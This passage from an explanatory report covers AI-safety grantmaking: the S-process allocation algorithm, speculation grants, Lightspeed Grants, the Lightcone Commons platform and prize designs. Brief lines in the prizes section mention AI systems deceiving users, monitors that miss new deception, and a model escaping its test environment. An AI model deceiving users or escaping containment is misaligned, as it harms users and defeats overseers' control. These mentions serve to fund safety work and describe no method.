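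A fuller example adds a second project, Birch, and two evaluators, Priya and Ben. Maria sets aside $200,000 and Tom $100,000 for the evaluators to direct. To keep the example short, the money moves in steps of $50,000. Everyone's curves are as follows.

| Whose value, and of what | 1st $50,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya, of Alder | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Priya, of Birch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
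| Ben, of Alder | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben, of Birch | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Maria, of Priya's choices | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Maria, of Ben's choices | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Tom, of Priya's choices | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tom, of Ben's choices | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The program makes six grants of $50,000.

| Step | Funder | Evaluator | Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maria | Priya (10, against 7 for Ben) | Alder (10, against 0 for Birch) |
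| 2 | Maria | Priya (8 against 7) | Alder (8 against 0) |
| 3 | Tom | Ben (9, against 5 for Priya) | Birch (9, against 5 for more Alder) |
| 4 | Maria | Ben (7 against 5) | Birch (7 against 5) |
| 5 | Maria | Priya (5 against 4) | Alder (6 against 0) |
| 6 | Tom | Ben (6 against 5) | Birch (4 against 3) |

Each project ends with $150,000. Ben liked Alder nearly as much as Birch, but he gave it nothing because Priya had already funded it. He could therefore spend all his money on Birch, which only he wanted. If he had been the only evaluator, he would have given Alder $50,000 of his $150,000.

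### One enthusiast is enough

A committee that averaged the same numbers would value Alder's successive steps at 9, 7, 5.5 and 2.5, and Birch's at 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5. With $300,000 to spend, it would give Alder $200,000 and Birch $100,000. If it also required an average of at least 5, Birch would get nothing. If ten more evaluators joined and agreed with Priya, Birch's best score would fall to 9/12 = 0.75 and an averaging committee would dismiss it, but under the S-process Ben could still fund it with whatever budget the funders gave him.

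The Survival and Flourishing Fund intentionally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that every evaluator is excited to fund, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. In the 2025 results, roughly a third of the successful applications got all their money from one of the three groups of evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI-safety organisations, was to receive $1.6 million, and a group of three people recommended all but $46,000 of it. The other groups didn't necessarily dislike the institute, because an evaluator may decline to fund a project simply because somebody else already has.

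When people's judgements are mostly noise, relying on one enthusiast has the same weakness in the S-process as in regranting. If twelve people estimate the value of a mediocre project, the most enthusiastic is probably the one who overestimated it most, and the S-process lets that person fund it. The damage is limited because each evaluator has a limited budget and the project must compete with that person's other favourites. But opposition doesn't count against a project directly. The algorithm treats an evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous the same as one who thinks it is useless, since both leave the funding to somebody else.

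Since at least 2024 the fund has added some averaging back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the evaluators' curves. In 2025 this simulated evaluator recommended $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. The safety research group FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, so many evaluators seem to have liked it moderately and few seem to have put it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing this way.

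The other main argument for the S-process is that it makes evaluators' disagreements more visible to the funder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts it with the usual foundation, where the donor gives general directions and leaves the details to the staff. In the S-process, evaluators compete in each round to convince the funder. Habryka argues that a foundation's staff share a reputation and therefore have reasons to hide their disagreements from the donor. Competing evaluators have much less reason to do so. Tallinn appears to favour some evaluators over others, because in 2021 the evaluator who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, and the differences have since grown.

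### Letting someone else pay

One weakness of the algorithm is that an evaluator can gain by understating the value of a project that someone else would fund. If Maria had said she put no value on Alder, Tom would have paid the full $150,000. Alder would have been no worse off, and Maria would have had another $66,667 for projects that Tom didn't like.

Evaluators face the same temptation. Suppose Priya and Ben each direct $100,000, and both think Alder is the best project and needs $100,000. Priya's second choice is a project called Cedar and Ben's is Birch, and each of these could also use $100,000.

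| What they report | Alder gets | Cedar gets | Birch gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both report honestly | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Priya pretends to prefer Cedar | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Both pretend to prefer their second choice | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Priya gains by lying if Ben is honest. If both lie, the project that both consider best gets nothing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been an evaluator for the fund four times. After his first round, in 2021, he wrote that evaluators had many ways to act strategically, and that doing so was especially tempting when another evaluator was about to fund something he considered harmful. Late in the round, evaluators could see the likely final grants, and so how much money would move if they adjusted a curve. He decided to report honestly and believed the others did too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*,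 still thinks people can game the system somewhat, but only in ways that would be obvious to everyone else.

An evaluator who praises Alder in a meeting but ranks it below Cedar in the software will have to explain why. The funder decides late in the process how much money each evaluator directs, and can cut the budget of anyone who seems to be cheating or exclude them from the next round. Mowshowitz says the fund does exclude people who try to cheat. Because nobody knows the final budgets, it is also hard for evaluators to work out which lies would help them.

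These restraints seem adequate for a dozen people who know each other and hope to be invited back. But most of the evidence for this comes from participants, who might not notice a small, careful lie. The restraints also work less well on funders, because Tallinn can drop a dishonest evaluator but a rich donor controls their own budget.

Some low values are honest rather than strategic. If Coefficient is certain to give Alder all it needs, another dollar from Tallinn is worth little there, and an honest evaluator should assign a low value. Evaluators often can't tell whether another funder is certain to pay or only likely to, so they can disagree in good faith about how much to lower a project's value.

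### Asking for more than you need

Applicants have benefited from the curves more easily than evaluators have. With the default straight line, suppose an evaluator's money runs out when the best remaining dollar does half as much good as a project's first dollar. The project then gets L/2, so if it says it can use $200,000, it gets $100,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, perhaps because it would not need to raise money next year, it gets the $200,000 it wanted. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but in 2021 they did not fully do so, and Mowshowitz advised applicants who wanted money to ask for a lot of it.

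The curves can also leave a project with too little money. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach, an evaluator in the 2026 round, described an experienced colleague whose first curves implied that no applicant could do any good with funding beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after Zach objected. Another evaluator, who thought he might be the person in question, said the numbers had made more sense in context but otherwise endorsed the criticism. Few people have ever had to estimate the value of a charity's two-millionth dollar, and the software uses careless estimates in the same way as careful ones.

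### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for some projects. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to grant on their own authority, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The programme, funded by Tallinn, has since grown to about 40 people and $20 million, four times as much as Manifund's regrantors have given away since 2023.

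The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how a person's budget grows or shrinks. In its example, Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. In the next round, the evaluators recommend a total of G dollars for the institute, and Tallinn pays it another max(0, G − $50,000). If G is $20,000, the institute keeps the extra $30,000.

The software then uses the evaluators' curves to work out what Alice's $50,000 was worth, counting the best dollar in the whole round as worth $1. If Alice is herself an evaluator, it leaves out her opinions. Tallinn also chooses a total sum for topping up budgets. Alice's share is:

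top-up = value of her grant × (Tallinn's total sum ÷ value of all speculation grants)

In the fund's example, the evaluators value Alice's grant at $33,000 and the fraction in brackets is 3. She gets back $33,000 × 3 = $99,000, which brings her total to $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. She would break even with a grant worth $50,000 / 3, or about $16,700. So when Tallinn is expanding the programme this fast, her grant needs to be only a third as good as the best dollar in the round for her to break even.

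This is a more exact version of what Manifund does when it gives more money to regrantors whose work looks good, and donors don't have to wait years for a result. But the evaluators judge how promising the grant looks a few months later, when it may have achieved nothing yet. Alice's surest way to a bigger budget is to predict what they will like. The FTX Future Fund's pay scheme gave its regrantors a similar incentive. Alice can back something the evaluators are likely to dislike, but she risks a smaller budget in future. It helps that she doesn't know who the next evaluators will be.

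In 2025 the speculation grants rarely exceeded the evaluators' later recommendations. The excess was $590,000 out of about $7.7 million, and nearly all of it went to four recipients. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000, and the evaluators recommended $383,000.

Speculation grants also largely determine who gets into the main round. An applicant needs one to be guaranteed consideration, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add other applications, but rarely do. About half of the speculation grants in the 2025 results were for $40,000 or less, often to organisations that later received much more. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, got $20,000 before a recommendation of $754,000. Grants like this seem to serve more to get applicants into the main round than to meet urgent needs. The people who hold the speculation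 grant budgets approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, just before and after the application deadline.

A project therefore usually needs two enthusiasts rather than one: first among the 40 or so people with speculation budgets, and then among the evaluators. The first decision can come within a week, but the fund promises no deadline. It can't pay individuals unless a charity receives the money for them.

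### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023 Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, tried to make the S-process quicker and easier for applicants. Its programme, Lightspeed Grants, had an application meant to take only an hour or two, accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million, and aimed to answer within 60 days. Applicants in a hurry could ask people with speculation budgets for a decision in 14 days. About five evaluators judged the other applications, and Tallinn was the main funder.

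Lightspeed used a different calculation to share the costs. Each evaluator first spent a whole budget as if nobody else were giving. If four evaluators each gave the same project $1,000, each got $750 back, because the project needed only $1,000 from the four combined. They spent the refunds on their next choices, and the program repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Like taking turns, this avoids paying for anything twice.

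About 600 applicants asked Lightspeed for $150 million, or $350 million if they received the most they could use. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants as good as those he had supported at earlier funds, and guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. The organisers had announced a budget of $5 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million, about 6% of what applicants had asked for and roughly half of what this evaluator would have funded.

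Money was scarcer than good applicants that year, so extra grantmakers would only have found more projects that Lightspeed could not afford. Muehlhauser described the opposite problem in 2026, and methods that suit one situation may not suit the other.

### How the fund has grown

The table adds up the fund's own totals for each year. The 2026 figure comes from Manifund's bulletin and covers only the main round.

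| Year | Amount | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $2.0M | One round |
| 2020 | $5.4M | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4M | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Two rounds and Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0M | A general round and one on secure AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9M | One round with three tracks |
| 2026 | $63M | Main round with three tracks |

Each round since late 2022 has distributed more than the fund estimated. This may be because funders settle their budgets after seeing the evaluations, so they can give more if the applications are good. Donors to an ordinary pooled fund have to give before they know what their money will fund.

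The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators in three tracks and Tallinn as the only funder. Six evaluators were on the Main Track. Three on the Freedom Track looked for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track looked for ways to help people with little power. All twelve could recommend money for any eligible application.

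| Source of the recommendation | Evaluators | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $6M–$12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none | $3.58M |

The three Freedom Track evaluators, who included Mowshowitz, directed an average of $4.7 million each, against $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. The track's focus on freedom explains little of this gap, since only $1.1 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone. More likely, Tallinn found their recommendations convincing and kept giving them money. The funder's curves are supposed to work this way, but it means that three members of a panel of twelve can direct 40% of the money.

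The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add to outside donations at a fixed rate. About $9.7 million of the recommendations depended on recipients first raising money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition did better in the algorithm because it counted some of the outside money as a benefit. Zach thought most evaluators in 2026 did not really understand how the pledges worked, and suspected that several had left the settings at their defaults.

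Other donors can use the evaluators' curves too. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated increasing the 2025 budget by $5 million or $15 million. METR, for example, would get another $220,000 with the smaller increase and another $1.21 million with the larger one. A donor could use the results as a rough guide to each group's room for more funding, though the evaluators had probably thought less carefully about dollars they didn't expect to spend.

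For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned the same three tracks, again with twelve evaluators, and expected them to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz then joined as the second funder. Excluding his $29 million, the main round came to about $34 million, almost exactly the 2025 total. The fund also planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million, with results due by the end of November.

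### Thirty hours for 200 applications

The number of proposals rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026, but the fund still told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. They had to skim every proposal and form an opinion on at least 50. That allows at most 36 minutes for each of those 50, before any time for meetings. If all twelve evaluators had kept to 30 hours, the round would have distributed $175,000 for each hour of evaluation, more than ten times the rate implied by Muehlhauser's estimate for a new Coefficient grantmaker.

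In practice, Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours and still felt short of time, although he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind and that the process "was clearly breaking down". Zach doesn't think he read a single application in full, because they were so long, and says evaluators often relied on AI summaries. One task gave them an hour to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in it, about 20 seconds per application.

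Zach also complained that nobody follows a grantee from one year to the next. Each round has a new panel, so evaluators know much less about grantees' histories than Coefficient's staff do. Many evaluators are new to grantmaking, and they lack the confidential information that professional grantmakers collect. Zach thought these problems made them pay too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money and whether Coefficient would fund it instead. Even so, he considered the fund clearly better than nothing, and guessed that its grants do more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same money.

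A member of the team that builds the software replied that evaluators do divide up the detailed work, and that the fund had fixed the worst bug within a day. The team was working on a better application, but worried that a shorter one would attract more careless proposals and leave even less time for the serious ones. Lightspeed received 600 applications, which suggests this worry is reasonable.

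Evaluators could spend hours on a project instead of minutes if the fund stopped asking each of them to look at everything. Lightcone Commons has dropped that requirement, and Mowshowitz planned to skip most projects outside his own interests when he evaluated there. With this approach, however, an application might go unread if none of the evaluators follows that area of work.

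## Lightcone Commons: a shared platform for many donors

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026, after helping invent the S-process and trying to speed it up with Lightspeed Grants. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, collects applications, recruits evaluators and calculates how donors should split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, and nobody has to commit money before seeing where it would go.

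### Habryka's case for the platform

Habryka (2026) argues in *Lightcone Commons* that the vast majority of philanthropists fail to give away many millions of dollars well. Applicants have good reason to oversell their projects. The facts that would correct their exaggerations are spread across many websites, and outsiders often can't judge how much more money an organisation could use. Many of the best grants are also small, so a rich donor must make many of these judgements.

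Donors who can't do all this themselves often ask relatives or trusted old friends to manage their giving. Habryka thinks foundations commonly drift away from what their donors want and rarely attract excellent judges. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote, "The world's best people don't want to evaluate grants for you in-particular." On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator can keep another job and advise every donor at once. A donor who loses confidence in an evaluator can stop following that person, which is easier than firing an old friend.

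Habryka offers no figures for how often foundations drift. Coefficient's trouble finding grantmakers who meet its standard gives some support to his claim about talent, though Coefficient had plenty of applicants.

Lightcone Commons also argues on its website that charitable donors, unlike investors, would rather be the last to pay. Early money buys an investor more of a promising company, but donors who let somebody else pay for the obvious projects can spend their own money on things that only they care about. A donor who keeps paying first may start to feel exploited and give less.

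Applicants should gain too, since they can reach many funders with one form. But separate funders give an applicant several independent chances. If all the evaluators read the same form and each other's comments, one person's bad first impression could spread to the rest. The S-process reduces this risk because one enthusiastic evaluator with a budget is enough to get an applicant funded, but that evaluator still has to notice the application.

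### One application, from form to payment

Lightcone Commons' *Apply* describes a form with four required parts: what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistics. Applicants can keep editing the form after they submit it. If they recently applied to Manifund, grantmaking.ai or the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightcone may already have imported that application. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, after some basic checks against fraud.

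By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read the application. They may show it to outside referees or reveal publicly that the researchers applied. Applicants with sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives. They give it several ratings from one to five stars, tag it by subject and attach a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. This means at least one person looks at an application even if it falls outside every evaluator's field. But an evaluator with little time will probably open the five-star applications first, so the staff may have considerable influence over what gets funded. A commenter on the launch post asked Habryka whether the staff would in effect be evaluating projects before the evaluators did.

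Each evaluator then ranks projects as if no one else were funding the round. One might want to give our two researchers the full $150,000, another only $50,000, and the rest nothing. Evaluators can write down their reasons, comment on each other's and record debates for donors to watch. Lightcone doesn't require any of this, but donors have little reason to follow an evaluator who doesn't explain their choices.

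Donors rank evaluators, projects or a mixture of the two. Habryka thinks a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. He recommends about ten hours for choosing among unfamiliar evaluators and about fifty for picking projects directly. The software combines the rankings using the S-process and shows each donor which grants would result.

At the end of the round, every donor locks in a total and a ranking. If one donor changes either, the others can respond, and the round closes only when they all approve. If donors keep repeating the same changes, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a donor. Donors promise to pay within two months of the budgets being locked. Lightcone permanently bars anyone who breaks this promise and tries to find replacement funding for the affected projects. The ban is a serious threat to a donor who wants to take part again, but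 it would have done little for FTX's grantees.

Donors can pay researchers directly, for instance from a donor-advised fund, or leave the contracts and transfers to Lightcone, which has a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company for other payments. Habryka told applicants to expect the money within a month of the announcement, sooner than the donors' deadline. He warned applicants in India and Russia that Lightcone probably couldn't pay them. A researcher in India suggested that Lightcone's company could buy research as a service, since Indian law treats such payments differently from foreign donations. Habryka promised to look into it.

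### Why this is not a pooled fund

Donors on Lightcone Commons, unlike donors to a pooled fund, see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they pay, and they can leave any time before the budgets are locked. Two donors who follow different evaluators may fund entirely different applications in the same round.

A pooled fund can join as a donor, with its staff as evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund both did this. Their managers had the control that Lightcone gives to donors, and the people who had given to those funds had no say in the round.

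A donor who spends ten hours on the platform and lets one evaluator allocate everything has delegated about as much judgement as a donor to a pooled fund, but can review the list of grants before paying. This review protects the donor against an evaluator with surprising tastes, but offers little protection against poor projects that look good on paper, because ten hours is too short to check them.

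Donor control may also leave the public with less information. Donors on Lightcone Commons decide whether to publish their grants, and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has published all its recommendations. If many donors keep their grants private, outsiders will find it harder to judge the platform's record.

### Paying first and getting the money back

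Even a quick round is too slow for some projects, so a donor can give a budget to a direct grantor, who can make grants immediately. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Habryka's team borrowed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors for Lightspeed Grants and planned its own separate group of "venture grantors" (*Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*).

In Habryka's example, a direct grantor gives a project $10,000. When the next round allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives only the rest. The table applies this rule to four possible results.

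| The round allocates | Back to the grantor's budget | New money for the project | Project's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the round rejects the project, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller, so the grantor has in effect insured the project against rejection. Habryka encourages donors to refund grantors part of a grant that nearly succeeded, and to give more money to grantors whose choices evaluators rate very highly. Donors decide on these top-ups themselves, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund calculates its top-ups with a formula.

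Without top-ups, a grantor who disagrees with the evaluators will soon run out of money. If a grantor starts with $100,000, spends the whole budget before each round, and is repaid 70% of it each time, the budget falls to $70,000, then $49,000, then $34,300. That decline is sensible if the evaluators are right about the other 30%, but direct grantors are most useful when they can see something the evaluators can't. Donors who want unusual grants will have to use their own judgement to top up budgets.

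The repayment may also come from a different donor. If Maria supplies the grantor's budget and Tom funds the project in the round, Tom's first $10,000 refills that budget. The project still has the $10,000 Tom was willing to give it, but some of his money supports the grantor's future choices.

Donors can review each direct grant themselves, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Habryka limited direct grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to get at least some money within one or two weeks of applying.

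### What the fees pay for, and whom they might bias

Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On a $45 million round at full rates, that would be:

- platform: 3% × $45 million = $1.35 million
- evaluators: 2% × $45 million = $900,000

The real totals should be lower. Lightcone gives discounts to large donors and waived both fees for the Long-Term Future Fund, and donors who choose projects directly have no evaluator to pay. Those donors still owe the 3%, even if they handle all the payments themselves.

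If $900,000 were split equally among the first round's fifteen evaluators, each would earn $60,000. Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 on each round, so someone who did the minimum would earn $750 to $1,000 an hour. The shares are unlikely to be equal. If three evaluators directed 40% of the money, as three did in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, they would earn $120,000 each.

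Lightspeed Grants paid its five evaluators a flat $20,000 each, according to the forum discussion *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, and running the programme took about eight months of staff time. The evaluators' pay came to about 1% of the $9.62 million in grants they recommended.

A percentage fee rewards evaluators for getting donors to spend, though it doesn't favour one charity over another, since $100,000 earns the evaluator $2,000 wherever it goes. Suppose donors offer an evaluator $5 million to direct, and the evaluator finds only $2 million of good grants. Admitting this cuts the fee from $100,000 to $40,000. The evaluator therefore has a reason not to return money for a later round, an option the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had.

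The fee also makes small grants unattractive to evaluators. An evaluator earns $20,000 from one grant of $1 million or from forty grants of $25,000, but the forty take far more work to find and check. This is a problem for the platform because its founder thinks many of the best grants are small. Evaluators also earn their fee when donors accept their advice, whatever the grants later achieve, so a persuasive evaluator with bad judgement could earn well for several rounds.

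A flat fee would avoid these problems, but it would give evaluators no financial reason to do more than the minimum. Donors can also drop anyone who seems to be padding a list. The bias is probably small while evaluators have other jobs and reputations to protect. It could grow if evaluation became their main income, which is possible because four $45 million rounds a year would bring each of fifteen evaluators an average of $240,000.

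Lightcone also earns more when donors spend more. One reader of Mowshowitz's post was puzzled that an organisation always said to be close to bankruptcy was preparing to coordinate other people's giving. A fee of up to $1.35 million per round would help Lightcone's finances, but it would also make Lightcone depend on keeping its biggest donors happy.

### What Habryka changed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

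The basic calculation is the same. Most of the changes remove requirements that Habryka disliked.

| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightcone Commons | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants normally need a speculation grant to enter a round | No such grant needed | Applicants without an early backer get equal consideration |
| Evaluators must skim every application | They can skip any of them | They can concentrate on subjects they know |
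| Evaluators must attend meetings | Discussion is optional | Donors can decide how much to trust an evaluator who stays silent |
| The software treats matching pledges specially | Evaluators treat them as ordinary evidence | A match should count only if it makes a grant more cost-effective |
| Special tracks and themed rounds | None | Neutral infrastructure shouldn't favour particular causes |
| AI tools that include a rubric for evaluators' notes | New tools that evaluators can use as they like | Habryka disliked the rubric and wanted to give them more freedom |
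| A new panel for each round | Evaluators can stay indefinitely | They can update an old ranking instead of starting again |

Someone familiar with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software replied that its rubric was only an optional nudge and was one of five to ten uses of AI in the 2026 round.

Dropping the speculation-grant requirement probably matters most to applicants, who now need one enthusiast instead of two. Keeping the same evaluators should help with Zach's complaint that nobody follows a grantee from year to year, especially as the evaluators will be able to read comments from earlier rounds.

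An example from the comments helps explain the reason for ignoring matching pledges. Coefficient spends Moskovitz's money, and Moskovitz also gives through Lightcone Commons. If a charity used a Coefficient grant to unlock a matching grant from him on the platform, he would be matching his own money. Evaluators can notice this and discount the match, but a fixed rule in the software might count it.

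Donors can still run their own themed calls. For instance, Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund, whose applicants will also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on keeping AI systems open to correction, ran its first round by email and funded eight of more than 100 applicants. It planned to move onto the platform for its second round.

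### The first round

At launch, Habryka expected donors to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors gave at least as much. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund offered about $2 million each. Timothy Telleen-Lawton was listed for about $200,000 and Andreas Stuhlmüller for about $100,000.

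These offers add up to about $24.3 million. By mid-October Nathan Young, one of the evaluators, expected the round to reach about $50 million, and Lightcone later settled on a forecast of about $45 million. The other $20 million or so must have come from larger gifts or new donors, but Manifund reports that the site no longer lists most donors' amounts. Tallinn and Moskovitz made about 60% of the original offers by value, and were also the only funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. So the platform started with more donors than that round had, but still relied heavily on the same two people.

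Habryka also found more evaluators. The launch post named seven for the first round, including himself, Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By November there were fifteen, including Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, both of whom Habryka had listed as people he hoped to recruit.

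Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka aimed to announce the results around 23 October. On 1 November Manifold, the prediction-market company, announced that donors on the platform had decided to give it $275,000. Lightcone had not yet published the results, but by mid-November it had announced that all the first-round grants were decided and posted a report about them on its website. The round seems to have finished roughly on time, and was about twice as large as planned.

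The main complaint at launch was about speed. The original schedule had a round every three months, with results two months after each deadline, so someone who just missed a deadline would wait five months for an answer. Habryka replied that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and answer applicants in two or three weeks on average. He expected Lightcone Commons to become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

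The second round was due to close in mid-December, about a month earlier than first planned, and applications were due three weeks before that. If Lightcone keeps this three-week gap when rounds become monthly, applicants will wait between three and about seven weeks, or five on average. Reducing the wait to two or three weeks would require evaluators to work faster as well as more often.

### Mowshowitz's support and his worry

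Mowshowitz supports the platform mainly because he expects many inexperienced donors to arrive soon, most of them very busy and with expertise in other fields. He thinks by default they will choose safe, familiar charities or cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes, while others will fall for people who prey on rich donors, or give nothing for years. He hopes Lightcone Commons will prevent some of this, and that ordinary foundations might eventually use it even for causes he cares less about.

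Mowshowitz also warns that new donors may reasonably fear what giving will do to their friendships, because people talk differently to someone who might fund them. A donor who follows evaluators can shift some of this pressure onto the evaluators. He worries that the platform could damage his "epistemic environment" (his ability to hear what people really think) and that of the other evaluators. Four rounds with the Survival and Flourishing Fund have not had this effect, so he is less worried now, but he plans to watch for it.

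His experience there may not be a good guide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds end, and two of its twelve evaluators in 2026 were anonymous. Lightcone wants evaluators to stay for many rounds. It allows pseudonyms, but Habryka says donors will probably trust a pseudonymous evaluator with less money. Applicants will therefore know who the evaluators are and can try to impress them all year round. The percentage fee adds to the pressure, because evaluators also have to impress donors.

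Mowshowitz tries to protect himself by remembering why people trust his judgement. He thinks they do because he spends his time understanding things and explaining them in public, and he would lose that if he tried to maximise his influence over grants. His public advice to donors has already become shorter. He published a long guide to nonprofits in 2024 and 2025 and planned another for 2026. But on 1 December, in *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had not had time to update it, and offered a shorter account of his top picks and of Lightcone Commons instead. He did not blame the platform for this. But anyone with $100 to give could use the old guide, whereas normally only people on Lightcone Commons can read its evaluators' notes.

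## Methods that need less grantmaker time: prizes, impact certificates and rapid grants

Lightcone Commons spreads the work of judging projects among more people, but someone still has to judge each project before it gets money. Assessing ten times as many projects therefore takes roughly ten times as many hours of evaluators' work.

One way to save grantmakers' time is to pay for results. The funder says what it wants and how much it will pay, and anyone can try. Another is to keep paying in advance but handle small grants by a standard procedure, with a short form and a fixed upper limit. Both methods still require judgement, but often at a different stage, and someone other than the funder may pay for the failures.

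### Prizes and the difficulty of stating the goal

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million between them, and one won in 2004. The organisers only had to check that the winner had made both flights, not work out in advance which design was best, and the other 25 teams bore their own losses. If every team fails, as in Google's contest for a private moon landing, the donor keeps the prize money.

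This works because a craft that passes the test has done what the donor wanted. In AI safety, a project can pass the test without achieving the goal. Suppose a donor offers $50 million for a monitor that catches 99% of an AI system's attempts to deceive its users. The judges need examples of deception to test it on, and the winning monitor may catch those but miss new ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to score well on it.

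Some goals are easier to specify. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that philanthropists fund prize competitions for verification technology, meaning tools for checking whether AI developers keep to an agreement. A donor could offer a prize for a tamper-proof seal on AI chips and pay independent engineers to spend three months trying to break it. The result would depend on the engineers' skill, but everyone could see whether they had broken the seal.

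Other AI-safety prizes have relied on judges' opinions. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for new ways to measure AI risks, attracted nearly 100 entries and gave $250,000 to eight of them, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. A grantmaker would ask similar questions. The judges could see finished work, but they still had to assess nearly 100 entries.

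About 90 SafeBench entrants won nothing. If each spent only two weeks on an entry, together they did about three and a half years of unpaid work. Many would probably have built and published their benchmarks anyway, but in that case the prize paid for little extra research.

When judges decide how good an entry is, entrants also can't be sure how much money is on offer. The AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 for ideas on two alignment problems, though the organisers warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. According to the winners' announcement, there were 118 submissions and seven final prizes, the largest of which was $16,000. The judges may have been right that no entry deserved more, but a researcher who had planned around $100,000 would have been disappointed.

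A single contest may also end before the best people have time to take it seriously. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for self-driving vehicles, and none finished. It doubled the prize to $2 million and ran the race again the next year, and five vehicles finished. A researcher might need a year or more to produce something worth a large AI-safety prize, and has little reason to start unless the prize will still be on offer when the work is done.

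### A prize for inspecting AI labs

The largest current AI-safety prize covered here avoids asking for a scientific breakthrough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's partner organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, is offering $5 million to $20 million for initiating inspections between frontier AI labs. The inspections would concern dangers that arise before a model's release, such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing it. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to another $5 million at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The prize therefore reaches its maximum if others contribute $10 million:

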